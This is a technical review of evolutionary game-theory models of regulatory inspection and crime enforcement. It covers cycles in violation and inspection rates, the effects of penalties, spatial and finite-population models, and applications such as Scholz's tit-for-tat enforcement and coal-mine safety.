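During neglect, violations are rising, but inspectors still find so few that the inspection rate keeps falling. In the alarm phase, visits cover their cost again, but too few inspectors make them to deter firms, so violations keep rising until 40 per cent of inspectors are inspecting. The crackdown then continues while violations fall, because each visit still finds enough to cover its cost. Once fewer than 20 per cent of firms violate, visits lose money and inspectors begin to relax. Enough of them still inspect to push violations down further, until the inspection rate drops below 40 per cent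 and neglect begins again.

Inspections therefore peak after violations do, and this delay causes the overshoot. The delay occurs because imitation takes time, even though everyone in the model sees current payoffs without error. When only 3 per cent of firms violate, there are few violators for others to copy, however profitable violating has become.

### Why the orbits close

The two rates return exactly to where they started because one combination of them never changes:

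H = x^k (1 − x)^(R − k) y^g (1 − y)^(p − g)

With the example's values, H = x(1 − x)⁴ y⁴(1 − y)⁶. H is constant along each orbit because the derivative of its logarithm with respect to time is zero. The terms in x add up to (k − Rx)(g − py) and the terms in y to (Rx − k)(g − py), which cancel. H is largest at the equilibrium and smaller on wider orbits. When both rates start at 50 per cent, H is about 0.00003, and solving for x at an inspection rate of 40 per cent gives the extremes of 3 and 53 per cent in the table.

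In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive this quantity in a slightly more general form. The paths they call "stable limit cycles" are actually closed orbits, so an accident that frightens firms into compliance for a year would change the size of all later swings.

### What the average firm does

Dividing the second equation by y(1 − y) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(y/(1 − y)) and its right side into Rx − k. Over one complete cycle, y returns to its starting value, so the changes on the left add up to zero. The average of Rx − k is therefore also zero, so the average violation rate is k/R. The same steps for the first equation give an average inspection rate of g/p.

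Tsebelis's paradox therefore still holds for average rates. The violation rate ranges from 3 to 53 per cent and averages 20 per cent, which is below the midpoint of 28 per cent because the population spends more time at low rates than at high ones.

In Andreozzi's version of this result, average violations equal the equilibrium value even if some players on both sides always play safe. This answers an older objection that the equilibrium might predict nothing if players are cautious. A firm in the example can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by complying, which is all it can expect at the mixed equilibrium, so a cautious manager has no reason to risk a violation. Inspectors can likewise guarantee themselves 0 by staying away. If 10 per cent of firms always comply, the others violate more often, about 22 per cent of the time, and the overall average is still 20 per cent.

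He extends the result to all learning rules in which better-paying strategies grow faster. The short proof above does not cover all of these rules, because it requires growth rates exactly proportional to the difference in payoffs. If inspectors responded weakly to small losses and strongly to large gains, for example, the changes would still add up to zero over a cycle, but the average violation rate could differ from k/R.

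Swings in the violation rate can cause more accidents even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose a serious accident happens only when two neighbouring plants violate at the same time, and its probability is the square of the violation rate. At a steady violation rate of 20 per cent, the probability is 0.04. If the rate is 5 per cent for four years and 80 per cent in the fifth, the average rate is still 20 per cent, but the average accident probability is 0.13, more than three times as high.

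### What a higher penalty does to the swings

Near the equilibrium, the orbits are almost ellipses, and each cycle takes approximately 2π divided by the square root of pR x*(1 − x*) y*(1 − y*). In the example, the product under the root is 10 × 5 × 0.16 × 0.24 = 1.92, so a cycle takes about 4.5 time units. With a penalty of 20, it takes about 3.9.

Ishikawa and Fontanari get 27 and 63 time units for the same two cases with equal numbers of firms and inspectors. All of the slowing comes from how they scale imitation. A player copies a more successful one with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest gain anyone in the game could make by switching. With a penalty of 10, the largest gain is the 6 that a caught violator would have saved by complying. With a penalty of 20, it is 16. The higher penalty thus makes every player respond 2.7 times more slowly to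 a given gain, including inspectors, whose own payoffs have not changed. The scaling keeps probabilities below 1, but the slowdown it causes is not a prediction about real enforcement, since there is no obvious reason why an inspector should reconsider less often because firms pay larger fines.

The size of the swings does not depend on this scaling. A higher penalty can make them much larger or somewhat smaller, depending on where the two rates stand when it takes effect. The conserved quantity gives the following ranges:

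| Starting violation and inspection rates | Violation rate with p = 10 | Violation rate with p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3% to 53% | below 0.1% to 83% |
| 20% and 40% | constant at 20% | 1% to 62% |
| 50% and 20% | 1% to 64% | 4% to 50% |

In the second row, parliament doubles the fine when the industry is in equilibrium, with 20 per cent of firms violating. Violating now earns 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −4, so violations fall at once and eventually reach 1 per cent, which makes the reform look successful. But inspectors now find almost nothing, and the inspection rate drops from 40 to 7 per cent. With so few inspections, even the doubled fine is a small risk, and violations climb to 62 per cent before inspections rise enough to bring them down. Violations still average 20 per cent over each cycle.

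A high penalty has this effect because it lowers the inspection rate needed to deter violations. An inspection rate of 40 per cent, which was exactly right for the old fine, is twice what the new one requires. The excess pushes violations so low that inspections collapse, and both rates must then recover from very low levels. In the third row, the inspection rate is already 20 per cent, which is too low for the old fine but right for the new one, so the higher penalty narrows the swings.

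Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same pattern with one inspector for every ten firms. If both rates start at 50 per cent, the peak violation rate approaches 100 per cent as the penalty grows, and the swings are smallest when g/p equals the initial inspection rate. They therefore call a higher penalty the worst possible choice for limiting the peak. That advice depends on their starting point. In this model, there would be no swings if a legislature raised fines and lowered the inspection rate to g/p at the same moment, with 20 per cent of firms violating.

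### When inspectors are few

Most regulators have far fewer inspectors than firms to inspect. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, one firm and one inspector reconsider their behaviour at each step. With 1,000 firms and 10 inspectors, each inspector reconsiders 100 times as often as each firm, so the inspection rate changes much faster than the violation rate.

In the extreme case, inspections switch almost instantly between none and all. Firms drift towards violation while nobody inspects, then back towards compliance while everybody does. If the violation and inspection rates both start at 50 per cent, the violation rate in the example swings between 4 and 50 per cent, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty changes only how long the stage with full inspections lasts. In the time units of the replicator equations, that stage takes about 0.55 if the penalty is 10 and 0.2 if it is 20.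 The stage without inspections takes about 0.8 with either penalty, because its length depends only on how much firms gain from violating.

This limit describes what happens if enforcement reacts faster than industry. Small agencies probably do not react faster, because their inspectors usually follow an annual plan and budget, while a plant manager can decide to skip a test at any time.

### Adding people who neither violate nor inspect

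In the two-population game, inspectors are a separate profession. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) instead models a single population of criminals, inspectors, and ordinary people who neither commit crimes nor inspect. The ordinary people are second-order free riders, meaning they benefit from inspection without contributing to it. Anyone can change role, as in an industry that polices itself.

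The players sit on a square lattice and meet their four nearest neighbours. A criminal takes g from each ordinary neighbour and gets g minus a fine from each neighbouring inspector. An inspector pays the inspection cost even if no neighbours are criminals, and earns a reward for each criminal found. Players tend to copy neighbours who do better, but they occasionally make errors.

Suppose the gain from a crime is 0.2 times the fine, the inspection cost 0.3 times and the reward 0.5 times. In units of the fine, when a criminal meets an ordinary person, the criminal gains 0.2 and the ordinary person loses 0.2. When an inspector meets an ordinary person, the inspector loses 0.3 and the ordinary person loses nothing. When an inspector meets a criminal, the inspector gains 0.2 and the criminal loses 0.8. Criminals therefore displace ordinary people, ordinary people displace inspectors, and inspectors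 displace criminals. In the simulations, this produces moving fronts, in which ordinary people spread into an area full of inspectors, criminals move in on them, and inspectors follow the criminals.

The cycle needs low or moderate inspection costs and a limited temptation to commit crimes. Perc and colleagues report exact thresholds for two cases, again as shares of the fine:

| Gain from crime | Reward for a detection | Inspection cost | Outcome |
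|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | below 0.5625 | all three roles, in a cycle |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5625 to 0.6075 | inspectors only |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | above 0.6075 | criminals only |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | below 0.765 | all three roles, in a cycle |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.765 to 0.925 | criminals and inspectors |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | above 0.925 | criminals only |

The second line looks odd because inspectors take over when inspecting becomes more expensive. The outcome depends on which role disappears first. If criminals wipe out the ordinary people while solid clusters of inspectors remain, the inspectors face only criminals and defeat them. If the cost is slightly higher, ordinary people displace the inspectors before such clusters can form, and nobody is left to stop the criminals. When inspections are cheaper, inspectors and ordinary people coexist long enough to keep the cycle going.

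A greater temptation, meaning a larger gain from crime, can also reduce crime up to a point. As the gain approaches the value at which the cycle ends, criminals displace so many ordinary people that they run out of victims, and the crime rate drops. Beyond that value, only criminals and inspectors remain, and crime rises with temptation.

Perc and colleagues attribute the cycle to spatial interactions and deny that cyclic dominance is built into the three strategies. That denial is too strong, because the payoffs in the example above form a cycle even without a lattice. They compare their results with a randomly mixing population only in the two-role game, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of space from the effect of the third role.

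The lattice does affect whether the cycle lasts. When Perc and colleagues replaced some links between neighbours with random long-distance ones, the average shares of the three roles barely changed at first, but the swings grew. Once between 5 and 10 per cent of the links were long-distance, the swings covered the whole population and two of the roles suddenly died out, leaving only ordinary people in one case and only criminals in another. With only local links, different areas are at different stages of the cycle, so their swings largely cancel out in the total. A national crime rate could then look steady while crime and enforcement rise and fall in every district.

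Local interaction can also end cycles. *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance* (2018) models polluting firms and auditors who may shirk. When everyone mixes at random, violation and inspection rates keep oscillating. On a spatial network, the rates still oscillate at some inspection costs, but at others the system reaches a lasting equilibrium and escapes heavy pollution. If inspections cost too much, auditing becomes ineffective and the few compliant firms disappear. The two spatial models differ on whether local contact creates cycles or can end them, probably because they have different roles. Firms and auditors already cycle without a third role, so the network can only preserve the cycle or stop it.

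### Milder and harsher punishers

*A double-edged sword* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2015) returns to the lattice. Once the three roles are in a cycle, a larger reward for catching criminals increases the share of ordinary people, even though their payoffs do not depend on the reward. The reward helps inspectors spread, and ordinary people spread by displacing inspectors. In the two-population game, a higher R lowered the violation rate, but here part of its benefit goes to those who leave inspection to others.

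Inspectors might be less easily displaced by ordinary people if they could spend less on inspection. Perc and Szolnoki therefore introduce three grades of inspector, who pay a third, two thirds or all of the inspection cost. Fines and rewards are scaled by the same fractions. At full scale, the fine is twice the inspection cost and the reward is three times the inspection cost.

As the temptation to commit crimes grows, the population passes through seven states:

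1. ordinary people, criminals and light punishers, in a cycle
2. criminals and light punishers
3. criminals, light and medium punishers
4. criminals and medium punishers
5. criminals, medium and heavy punishers
6. criminals and heavy punishers
7. criminals only

Ordinary people survive only in the first state, so the cycle does too. That state covers a much narrower range of temptation than the cycle does with a single type of punisher. Yet crime is lower than with uniform punishment only when temptation is low, and over most of the range uniform punishment keeps crime as low or lower.

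The reason is that milder punishers displace harsher ones. In one set of simulations, Perc and Szolnoki leave out ordinary people and heavy punishers and start with areas of criminals, light punishers and medium punishers. When the gain from crime is half the full fine, medium punishers can drive out criminals on their own, but light punishers cannot. Light punishers still displace medium ones because they have lower costs. Criminals then face only weak fines and settle at about 46 per cent of the population. The light punishers free-ride on the medium ones, which is the problem that grading the punishers was supposed to solve.

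When the gain from crime is 0.7 times the fine, light and medium punishers both survive, and criminals make up about 27 per cent of the population. Medium punishers limit criminals' earnings, while light punishers keep their costs low enough to compete. At 0.9, medium punishers and criminals together displace the light punishers, and the criminals' share returns to about 40 per cent. Within the states that contain two grades of punisher, a larger gain from crime can therefore mean less crime, but no combination of grades eliminates it.

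## Which assumptions keep the cycles going, and which end them?

The inspection game has closed orbits only if the value of a violation doesn't depend on how many competitors violate, players change strategy only by imitating others, there is no randomness, and inspectors don't plan ahead. If one of these conditions fails, the swings may die out, settle at a fixed size, or grow until a strategy disappears.

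The examples use the earlier values: a gain of 4 from a violation, a penalty of 10, an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 5. In equilibrium, 20 per cent of firms violate and 40 per cent of inspectors inspect, and a cycle takes about 4.5 time units.

### When firms affect one another

Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, examine games between two populations with two strategies each. They prove that if all payoffs come from meetings with the other population, a mixed rest point is either a centre, surrounded by closed orbits, or a saddle, which paths approach from some directions and leave in others. The inspection game meets this condition because a firm's payoff depends on the inspectors and not on other firms, so the game's mixed equilibrium cannot attract nearby paths.

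Real firms compete with one another. Suppose violators profit by undercutting compliant rivals, so that a violation is worth less when fewer compliant rivals remain. The gain might then be 4.2 − x instead of 4, where x is the violation rate. The equilibrium stays where it was, since the gain is still 4 when 20 per cent of firms violate. But whenever violations rise above that level, violating becomes less profitable, which slows the rise. Under Song and colleagues' stability formula, each small swing is about 30 per cent smaller than the one before, and the industry spirals in to the equilibrium. (A penalty that increases with the violation rate works in the same way.)

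The swings grow if violations become more attractive as they spread, for instance because they carry less stigma. With a gain of 3.8 + x, each small swing is about 44 per cent larger than the last. Eventually the industry swings between almost no violations and almost universal violation, and inspections follow, swinging between almost none and almost universal. Song and colleagues show a path of this kind, which passes close to one extreme state after another and never settles.

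They also drew the payoffs of a million games at random. A mixed rest point existed in about 22 per cent of the games and attracted nearby paths in a quarter of those. Regulators and firms do not draw their payoffs at random, so these figures don't measure how often real industries settle down. But the results show that the permanent closed orbit is a special case, which disappears once players' payoffs also depend on their own population.

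### Experimenting, delays and limit cycles

The learning rule matters as much as the payoffs. If firms and inspectors usually imitate but occasionally switch at random, the equation for violations gains the term 0.01(1 − 2x) and the one for inspections gains 0.01(1 − 2y), where y is the inspection rate. Both terms push the rates towards 50 per cent, and they matter most when a strategy is very rare and imitation is slow. In the example, each small swing is now about 14 per cent smaller than the one before. The closed orbits disappear, and every path converges to a rest point very close to the old equilibrium.

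Slow information has the opposite effect. If inspectors respond to the violation rate from 0.1 time units ago, a delay of only about a fiftieth of a cycle, small swings grow by more than half in each cycle. Many inspectorates plan this year's visits using last year's findings, so a model that assumes up-to-date information probably understates how unstable enforcement can be.

A limit cycle needs an outward push that drives paths away from the equilibrium and an inward push that keeps them away from the extremes. The stigma example provides the first, and random switching provides the second. With a gain of 3.8 + x and the same rate of random switching, small swings grow by about 24 per cent per cycle, but the violation rate can't reach 0 or 100 per cent because random switching always brings back the missing strategy. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in a two-variable system that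 can neither settle nor escape must approach a repeating loop. If players switch at random more than about two and a half times as often, the inward push outweighs the outward one and the cycle disappears.

The conditions differ for a single population. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) shows that when players meet in pairs and strategies do not mutate, a limit cycle requires at least four strategies. Toupo and Strogatz found one with three strategies when they allowed mutation.

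Chakraborty and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a stable limit cycle. They compare the cycling population with a small group of mutants whose mix of strategies may also change over time. If the residents earn more than any such group on average over a full cycle, the cycle attracts nearby paths. A cycle of this kind that involves every strategy cannot coexist with a stable mix that resists mutants.

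The optional public goods game with punishers has four strategies, so their number does not rule out a limit cycle. However, its payoffs depend on the whole group, so the condition for games between pairs does not directly apply.

### What chance does to the cycle

In a finite population, chance eventually ends the closed orbits. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half of the citizens violate and half of the inspectors inspect. Each inspection lowers an inspector's payoff by 1, and each detection raises it by 4. Players change strategy only by imitating others, so each run ends when only one strategy is left in each population.

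They repeated every setting 100,000 times and counted how often violations died out. For a given gain, violations disappeared in almost every run if the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain. With penalties in between, runs were much more likely to end with everyone violating.

The closed orbits help explain this pattern. The table uses a gain of 5 and shows how low each group would fall without random events.

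| Penalty | Fewest violators out of 1,000 | Fewest inspectors who inspect, out of 100 | Fewest inspectors who stay away, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66 | 16 | less than 1 |
| 20 | 57 | 2 | 32 |
| 100 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 47 |

The outcome depends on which group gets close to zero first. With a penalty of 100, caught violators lose so much that they quickly change their behaviour, and violators disappear before inspectors do. With a penalty of 20, violations fall at first, but 57 violators remain. Inspectors then give up until only two still inspect. If chance removes those two, there are no inspectors left to copy, so inspections end for good and everyone violates.

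With a penalty of 6, a caught violator loses only 1 compared with complying, so violations stay common long enough for nearly all inspectors to become active. Once no inactive inspectors remain, inspections never stop and violations die out, though Ishikawa and Fontanari describe the process as extremely slow. The outcome is also wasteful, because the agency keeps inspecting everyone after the last violation.

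To suppress violations reliably, a penalty has to be high in absolute terms, not just relative to the gain from violating. In the simulations, a penalty of 10 does not reliably suppress violations even when the gain is a small fraction of that. The paper attributes this to how it scales imitation, but that scaling slows citizens as well as inspectors, so it mainly changes how long a run takes. The more important factor is that caught violators respond to the large penalty, while inspectors still respond to payoff differences of 1 or 3, so violations can disappear before inspectors react.

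The result changes again if there are very few inspectors, who react much faster than citizens in this model. If fewer than 25 per cent of citizens violate at the start, visits lose money, so all inspectors soon stop inspecting and everyone then learns to violate. If more than 25 per cent do, all inspectors become active and violations disappear. A population that starts with 10 per cent violators can therefore end up with more violations than one that starts with 50 per cent. In the extreme case, neither the penalty nor the gain affects the outcome.

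This finding is a weak basis for policy because it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that small agencies react faster than industry. If firms reacted much faster, the starting inspection rate would matter more than the starting violation rate. The second is that inspections cannot resume once every inspector has stopped. A real agency can restart them after an accident or on a minister's orders. With such restarts, chance would keep disturbing the system instead of bringing it to rest, and irregular swings could continue.

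### One regulator instead of many inspectors

A regulator that sets the inspection rate centrally can avoid the delay that makes imitating inspectors overshoot. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, keep a large population of imitators but replace the inspectors with a single authority that sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the inspection rate that is best for itself.

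Suppose an inspection catches a violator 80 per cent of the time. A violator gains 4 if not caught. If caught, it forfeits that gain and pays a fine of 8.5. Inspecting a share y of firms costs 2.5y² per firm, so each additional inspection costs more than the last. The regulator keeps the fines and loses 4 for each violation it misses. With these values, its best inspection rate is twice the violation rate, up to 100 per cent.

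If 30 per cent of firms violate, the regulator inspects 60 per cent of all firms, and violations fall. If 10 per cent violate, it inspects 20 per cent, and violations rise. The violation rate moves to 20 per cent without overshooting. Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove that this mix is stable whenever each additional inspection costs more than the previous one. The system cannot cycle because the violation rate now determines the inspection rate, so a single number describes the whole system.

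Higher fines also reduce violations in this version. If the fine increases from 8.5 to 21, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent and the violation rate from 20 to 5 per cent, partly because the regulator keeps the fines. But even if the reward for a detection stayed the same, the violation rate would fall to 10 per cent, because an additional inspection costs less when there are fewer of them. Tsebelis's paradox therefore depends on a constant cost per inspection, as well as on a reward that doesn't increase with the fine.

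Centralising the decision ends the cycle only if the regulator also responds quickly. The assumption that the regulator sees violations at once is weak, because regulators find many violations only by inspecting, and they need time to hire staff and change their plans. In the example, the violation rate no longer settles if the regulator responds with a delay of more than about 0.5 time units.

Stigma has a different effect here than it had with two populations of imitators. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add a moral cost of violating that is high when violations are rare and falls steeply once they become common. The violation rate can then be stable at either a low or a high level. If the authority gradually reduces the fine, violations increase only slightly at first, then jump to the high rate when the fine falls below a critical value. Restoring the old fine may not bring them back down,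 because the norm that supported compliance has gone. An enforcement record from such an industry could show a long rise in violations that looks like the first half of a cycle but never reverses by itself.

#### Regulators that look ahead

A forward-looking regulator considers how its inspections will affect future violations. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) studies such an inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders, and finds that the inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection probability in advance.

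The original example shows why commitment is valuable. Suppose the reward of 5 is the harm that an inspection prevents when it finds a violation. In the mixed equilibrium, the regulator's expected loss is 1 per firm, because 20 per cent of firms violate and each uninspected violation causes a harm of 5. If the regulator always inspected slightly more than 40 per cent of firms, all of them would eventually comply, and it would lose only the inspection cost of about 0.4 per firm. However, it would have to keep inspecting after it stopped finding violations. Imitating inspectors would stop inspecting at that point, and the cycle would start again.

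Foresight does not guarantee compliance, however, since an agency that cares only about detections would still keep violations slightly profitable.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a regulator that plans ahead, and find the same long-run violation and inspection rates as with the short-sighted one. This result comes from how they define the regulator's payoff. At an inspection rate of 40 per cent, the regulator catches 32 per cent of violators, so each violating firm brings in 0.32 × 8.5 = 2.72 in expected fines and causes 0.68 × 4 = 2.72 in expected losses. These cancel out, so the regulator has no reason to care how many firms violate. If a violation could cause an explosion, the harm would far exceed the firm's savings, and a forward-looking regulator would want fewer violations.

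They call the resting point an unstable saddle, which is the normal result in planning problems like this one and does not produce cycles. The regulator chooses its own inspection rate, and for each violation rate near the resting point, one choice leads there.

Cycles may return if inspections become cheaper per firm as their number grows, for example because most of the cost is a laboratory. Kolokoltsov and colleagues calculate that paths then spiral away from the resting point, and they expect the regulator to alternate between too little and too much enforcement. Their calculation is not a reliable guide to what the regulator would do, because with such costs the conditions they use identify its worst inspection rate instead of its best. Alternating between extremes can still save money, however. If inspecting all firms costs 1 unit and inspecting 40 per cent of them costs 0.6, a regulator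 could inspect all firms 40 per cent of the time and none otherwise, and pay only 0.4 on average for the same number of inspections. In their model the regulator could switch from one moment to the next, so long phases would require a reason not to switch too often.

### When restarting inspections is expensive

The cost of restarting inspections can keep the cycles going. An agency that has not inspected an industry for some time may need to hire specialists, buy equipment and learn how firms now operate. Dilmé and Garrett (2017) show in *Residual Deterrence* that these costs can produce alternating phases even if everyone is fully rational and looks as far ahead as their situation requires.

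In each period, the regulator faces a new firm, which knows only when previous convictions took place. Firms differ in how much they would gain from a violation, so fewer of them violate when they think an inspection is likely. The regulator earns a reward for a conviction, pays for each period of inspection, and pays an additional start-up cost if it did not inspect in the previous period. The game then goes through the following steps:

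1. **A conviction reveals that the regulator was inspecting.** Firms know that it does not have to pay the start-up cost to continue. They consider another inspection likely, and few of them violate.
2. **Some regulators stop, and others continue.** With so few violations, an inspection seldom pays for itself. But a regulator that stops must pay the start-up cost again when violations return. After a conviction these considerations balance exactly, so the regulator continues with a certain probability.
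3. **Every quiet period makes firms less cautious.** If the regulator had been inspecting, it might have caught someone. Suppose firms think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is inspecting, and 20 per cent of firms violate. After one period without a conviction, the odds of inspection fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 55 per cent.
4. **Violations return to their usual level.** Once firms are sufficiently unconcerned, inactive regulators start inspecting again with a small probability. This keeps the perceived risk and the violation rate constant until the next conviction.

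Without a start-up cost, past convictions would have no effect, and each period would be the same as a single inspection game. Dilmé and Garrett give a formula for the violation rate between the end of deterrence and the next conviction. Suppose a conviction earns 5, an inspection costs 1 and the regulator values the next period at 90 per cent of the current one. Then 20 per cent of firms violate in this phase if there is no start-up cost, 27 per cent if it is 1 and 37.5 per cent if it is 2. A higher start-up cost also prolongs the phase of low violations after a conviction. An agency whose convictions have a lasting effect may therefore have more violations overall, because it is slow to start inspecting. Dilmé and Garrett prove that lower start-up costs reduce the long-run average violation rate if the periods are short enough.

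These phases differ from the cycle of imitators because violations drop suddenly after a conviction and then rise gradually, and the time between convictions is random. Firms also respond to what they believe about inspections, not to the inspection rate itself. An inspection that finds nothing remains secret and deters nobody, so the regulator can't build a reputation for vigilance as it could if its inspection rate affected firms directly.

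Publishing all inspections can increase violations. With a start-up cost of 2, the share of firms violating would be 20 per cent after a period with an inspection and 60 per cent after a period without one. The second figure is higher because when firms know the regulator is inactive, violations have to be very common before it is worth the regulator paying the start-up cost. Dilmé and Garrett find that disclosure raises the average violation rate if periods are short, but can raise or lower it if they are longer.

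The regulator's motives also affect whether the cycles continue. If it cares only about preventing harm and gains nothing from convictions themselves, the cycles can continue, because each conviction deters firms for a while. But the model then has another equilibrium, in which convictions deter nobody, the regulator never inspects and all firms violate. Rational behaviour alone does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

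A simpler, psychological explanation for lower offending after a conviction is that people may give too much weight to recent events. If firms wrongly believe inspections are more likely after a conviction, new convictions must become rarer, because there are fewer offenders to catch. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, inspections really are more likely, so convictions can become either rarer or more frequent. An increase in convictions would count against a purely psychological explanation.

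### Strategies that the models leave out

In the public goods game, the results depend on which strategies players may use and how easily they discover them. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) question the usual assumption that a player who experiments is equally likely to try any strategy. For example, non-participants may hesitate to join because taking part is risky.

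In Traulsen and Hauert's model with very rare mutations, punishers dominate a population of 92 for 94 per cent of the time and non-participants for 2 per cent. If non-participants experiment a tenth as often as other players, their share rises to 17 per cent, and if they experiment a fiftieth as often, it rises to about 50 per cent. Punishers still resist defectors as well as before, but non-participants gain share because the population takes much longer to leave a state in which nobody participates.

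A more serious problem is that players in the standard models can fine defectors but not contributors. Firms might boycott a competitor that reports a safety defect or exceeds the usual standard. Suppose Traulsen and Hauert's model had a fifth strategy of staying out of the game and fining anyone who contributes. With the earlier values, each fine costs the contributor 1 and the player who imposes it 0.3.

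These hostile non-participants can take over from defectors, since they earn 1 and defectors earn nothing. Contributors cannot then displace them, because two contributors in a group with three hostile non-participants each earn 2 from the game and pay 3 in fines, for a net of −1. Two punishers in such a group do just as badly. The hostile state ends only when ordinary non-participants replace the hostile ones by chance, which is as slow as the drift that ends a period of punishment.

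The punishers' long-run share falls from (N + 2)/(N + 8) to (N + 2)/(2N + 9), where N is the number of players. For 92 players, it drops from 94 to 49 per cent, and hostile non-participants dominate for another 49 per cent of the time. The population alternates between long periods in which players enforce contributions and long periods in which they suppress them. Defectors who fine contributors would make little difference in this calculation, because non-participants displace them as easily as they displace other defectors. In a compulsory game, where nobody can displace defectors, such fines would make it even harder for contributors to return.

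Most inspection models have a similar limitation, because they allow a firm only to violate or comply. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also let firms choose how serious their violations are, with fines proportional to seriousness. The equilibrium then determines only the average seriousness. An average of 1 could mean that every firm commits a violation of size 1, or that one firm in ten commits a violation of size 10 and the rest comply. The number of violators could therefore change considerably without any change in the payoffs, and a count of violations could swing while the average harm stays steady.

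### Assumptions and their effects

| Assumption | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on the other population | A mixed rest point never attracts all nearby paths; the inspection game has closed orbits | Song and colleagues |
| Violating becomes less profitable as it spreads | Swings die out | Calculated from the stability formula of Song and colleagues |
| Violating becomes more profitable as it spreads | Swings grow; random switching can turn them into a limit cycle | Calculated from the replicator equations |
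| One population, pairwise payoffs, no experimenting | A limit cycle needs at least four strategies | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Few enough players for chance to matter, who only imitate | The cycle ends; very high and very low penalties both tend to eliminate violations | Ishikawa and Fontanari |
| Very few inspectors, who react quickly | The starting violation rate decides whether violations disappear or take over | Ishikawa and Fontanari |
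| A single regulator that responds at once, with rising marginal costs | Violations settle at a stable rate | Kolokoltsov and colleagues |
| A forward-looking inspector facing short-sighted offenders | The inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate | Andreozzi |
| Hidden inspections that are expensive to restart | Violations drop after each conviction and then return | Dilmé and Garrett |
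| Non-participants rarely try to join | Non-participation can replace punishment as the most common state | García and Traulsen |
| Non-participants may fine contributors | Punishers dominate about half of the time instead of nearly always | Calculated from Traulsen and Hauert's model |

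## How have the models been applied to regulated industries?

Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) models an agency that deals with the same firms year after year and remembers how each behaved. The model predicts stable compliance instead of cycles. Most later applications return to anonymous populations of firms and inspectors, and many of them produce cycles.

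### A regulator that remembers

Scholz's example gives the firm's yearly costs and the yearly cut in pollution:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Two California cases inspired these figures. In one, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent and cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz's figures are rough estimates for these two cases and hypothetical for the other two cells.

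In a single encounter, evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is flexible or strict, and being strict gains the agency 25 tons whether the firm complies or evades. The firm therefore evades and the agency is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and gets the agency 75 tons. Both would prefer the outcome where the firm complies and the agency is flexible, at $2 million and 100 tons. In the inspection game, by contrast, an inspector who faces a compliant firm would rather not inspect.

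Scholz's solution is tit for tat, in which the agency is strict with a firm that evaded in the last period and flexible with every other firm. If next year's costs count for 80 per cent as much as this year's, which Scholz considers typical of an industrial company, always complying costs a firm $10 million in total. Always evading costs it $13 million, and alternating, starting with evasion, costs it $11.7 million.

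In general, complying is best if the weight w that a firm gives to the next period satisfies

w > max[(t − r)/(r − s), (p − s)/(t − p)]

The firm's payoffs from complying and evading are r and t when the agency is flexible, and s and p when it is strict. The first fraction is the $1 million that a compliant firm saves by evading once, divided by the extra $2 million it pays if it complies under strict treatment in the next period. The second fraction applies to a firm that has just evaded. Complying now costs it $1 million more than evading again, but earns it flexible treatment next time, worth $2 million. Both fractions are 0.5, so a firm with a weight of 0.8 complies.

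The agency can also change the threshold. In a second example, Scholz calculates that the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.23 if the agency lets compliant firms use methods that cost 10 per cent less. If the agency instead demands more of them, adding $150 to a compliance cost of about $9,400, the threshold rises to 0.92.

### Why Scholz's firms do not cycle

Scholz assumes that firms occasionally review their strategy and have a better than even chance of choosing a cheaper one. If they choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, compliance rises steadily to about 90 per cent. It does not overshoot, because the agency responds to each firm's own record, so a firm that evades can expect strict treatment even if all its competitors comply. In the inspection game, by contrast, low violation rates make inspectors ease off on every firm, so violating becomes attractive again.

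This result assumes that the agency learns by the end of each period which firms evaded. Scholz represents uncertainty by making the periods longer. If detection takes two years, the weight of the next period falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it takes four years, the weight falls to 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, and evading becomes the cheaper choice. Slow detection is a realistic concern, since Scholz cites one inspector for every 1,515 sites at the US workplace safety agency, compared with one for every 77 at the federal food-processing inspectorate.

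The agency must also keep rewarding compliant firms with lighter enforcement. Suppose it has $100 per firm to spend on enforcement and needs only $80 for each compliant firm. If it spends the savings on closer scrutiny, every firm faces the full $100 again once all of them comply, and the reward is gone. Each firm still complies, because a lone evader would attract even more scrutiny, but firms that resisted together could force the agency to back down. A well-publicised disaster can have a similar effect if the agency then cracks down on every firm, including those with good records.

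### Coal mines and the standard model

*Historical evolution and benefit–cost explanation of periodical fluctuation in coal mine safety* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) describes periodic swings in Chinese coal-mine supervision and explains them with a game between the mining industry and its supervisors. In the paper's numerical example, the starting state and the payoffs determine the size of the swings. This fits the closed orbits of the inspection game, but makes the theory hard to test, because a suitable starting point can produce swings of almost any size.

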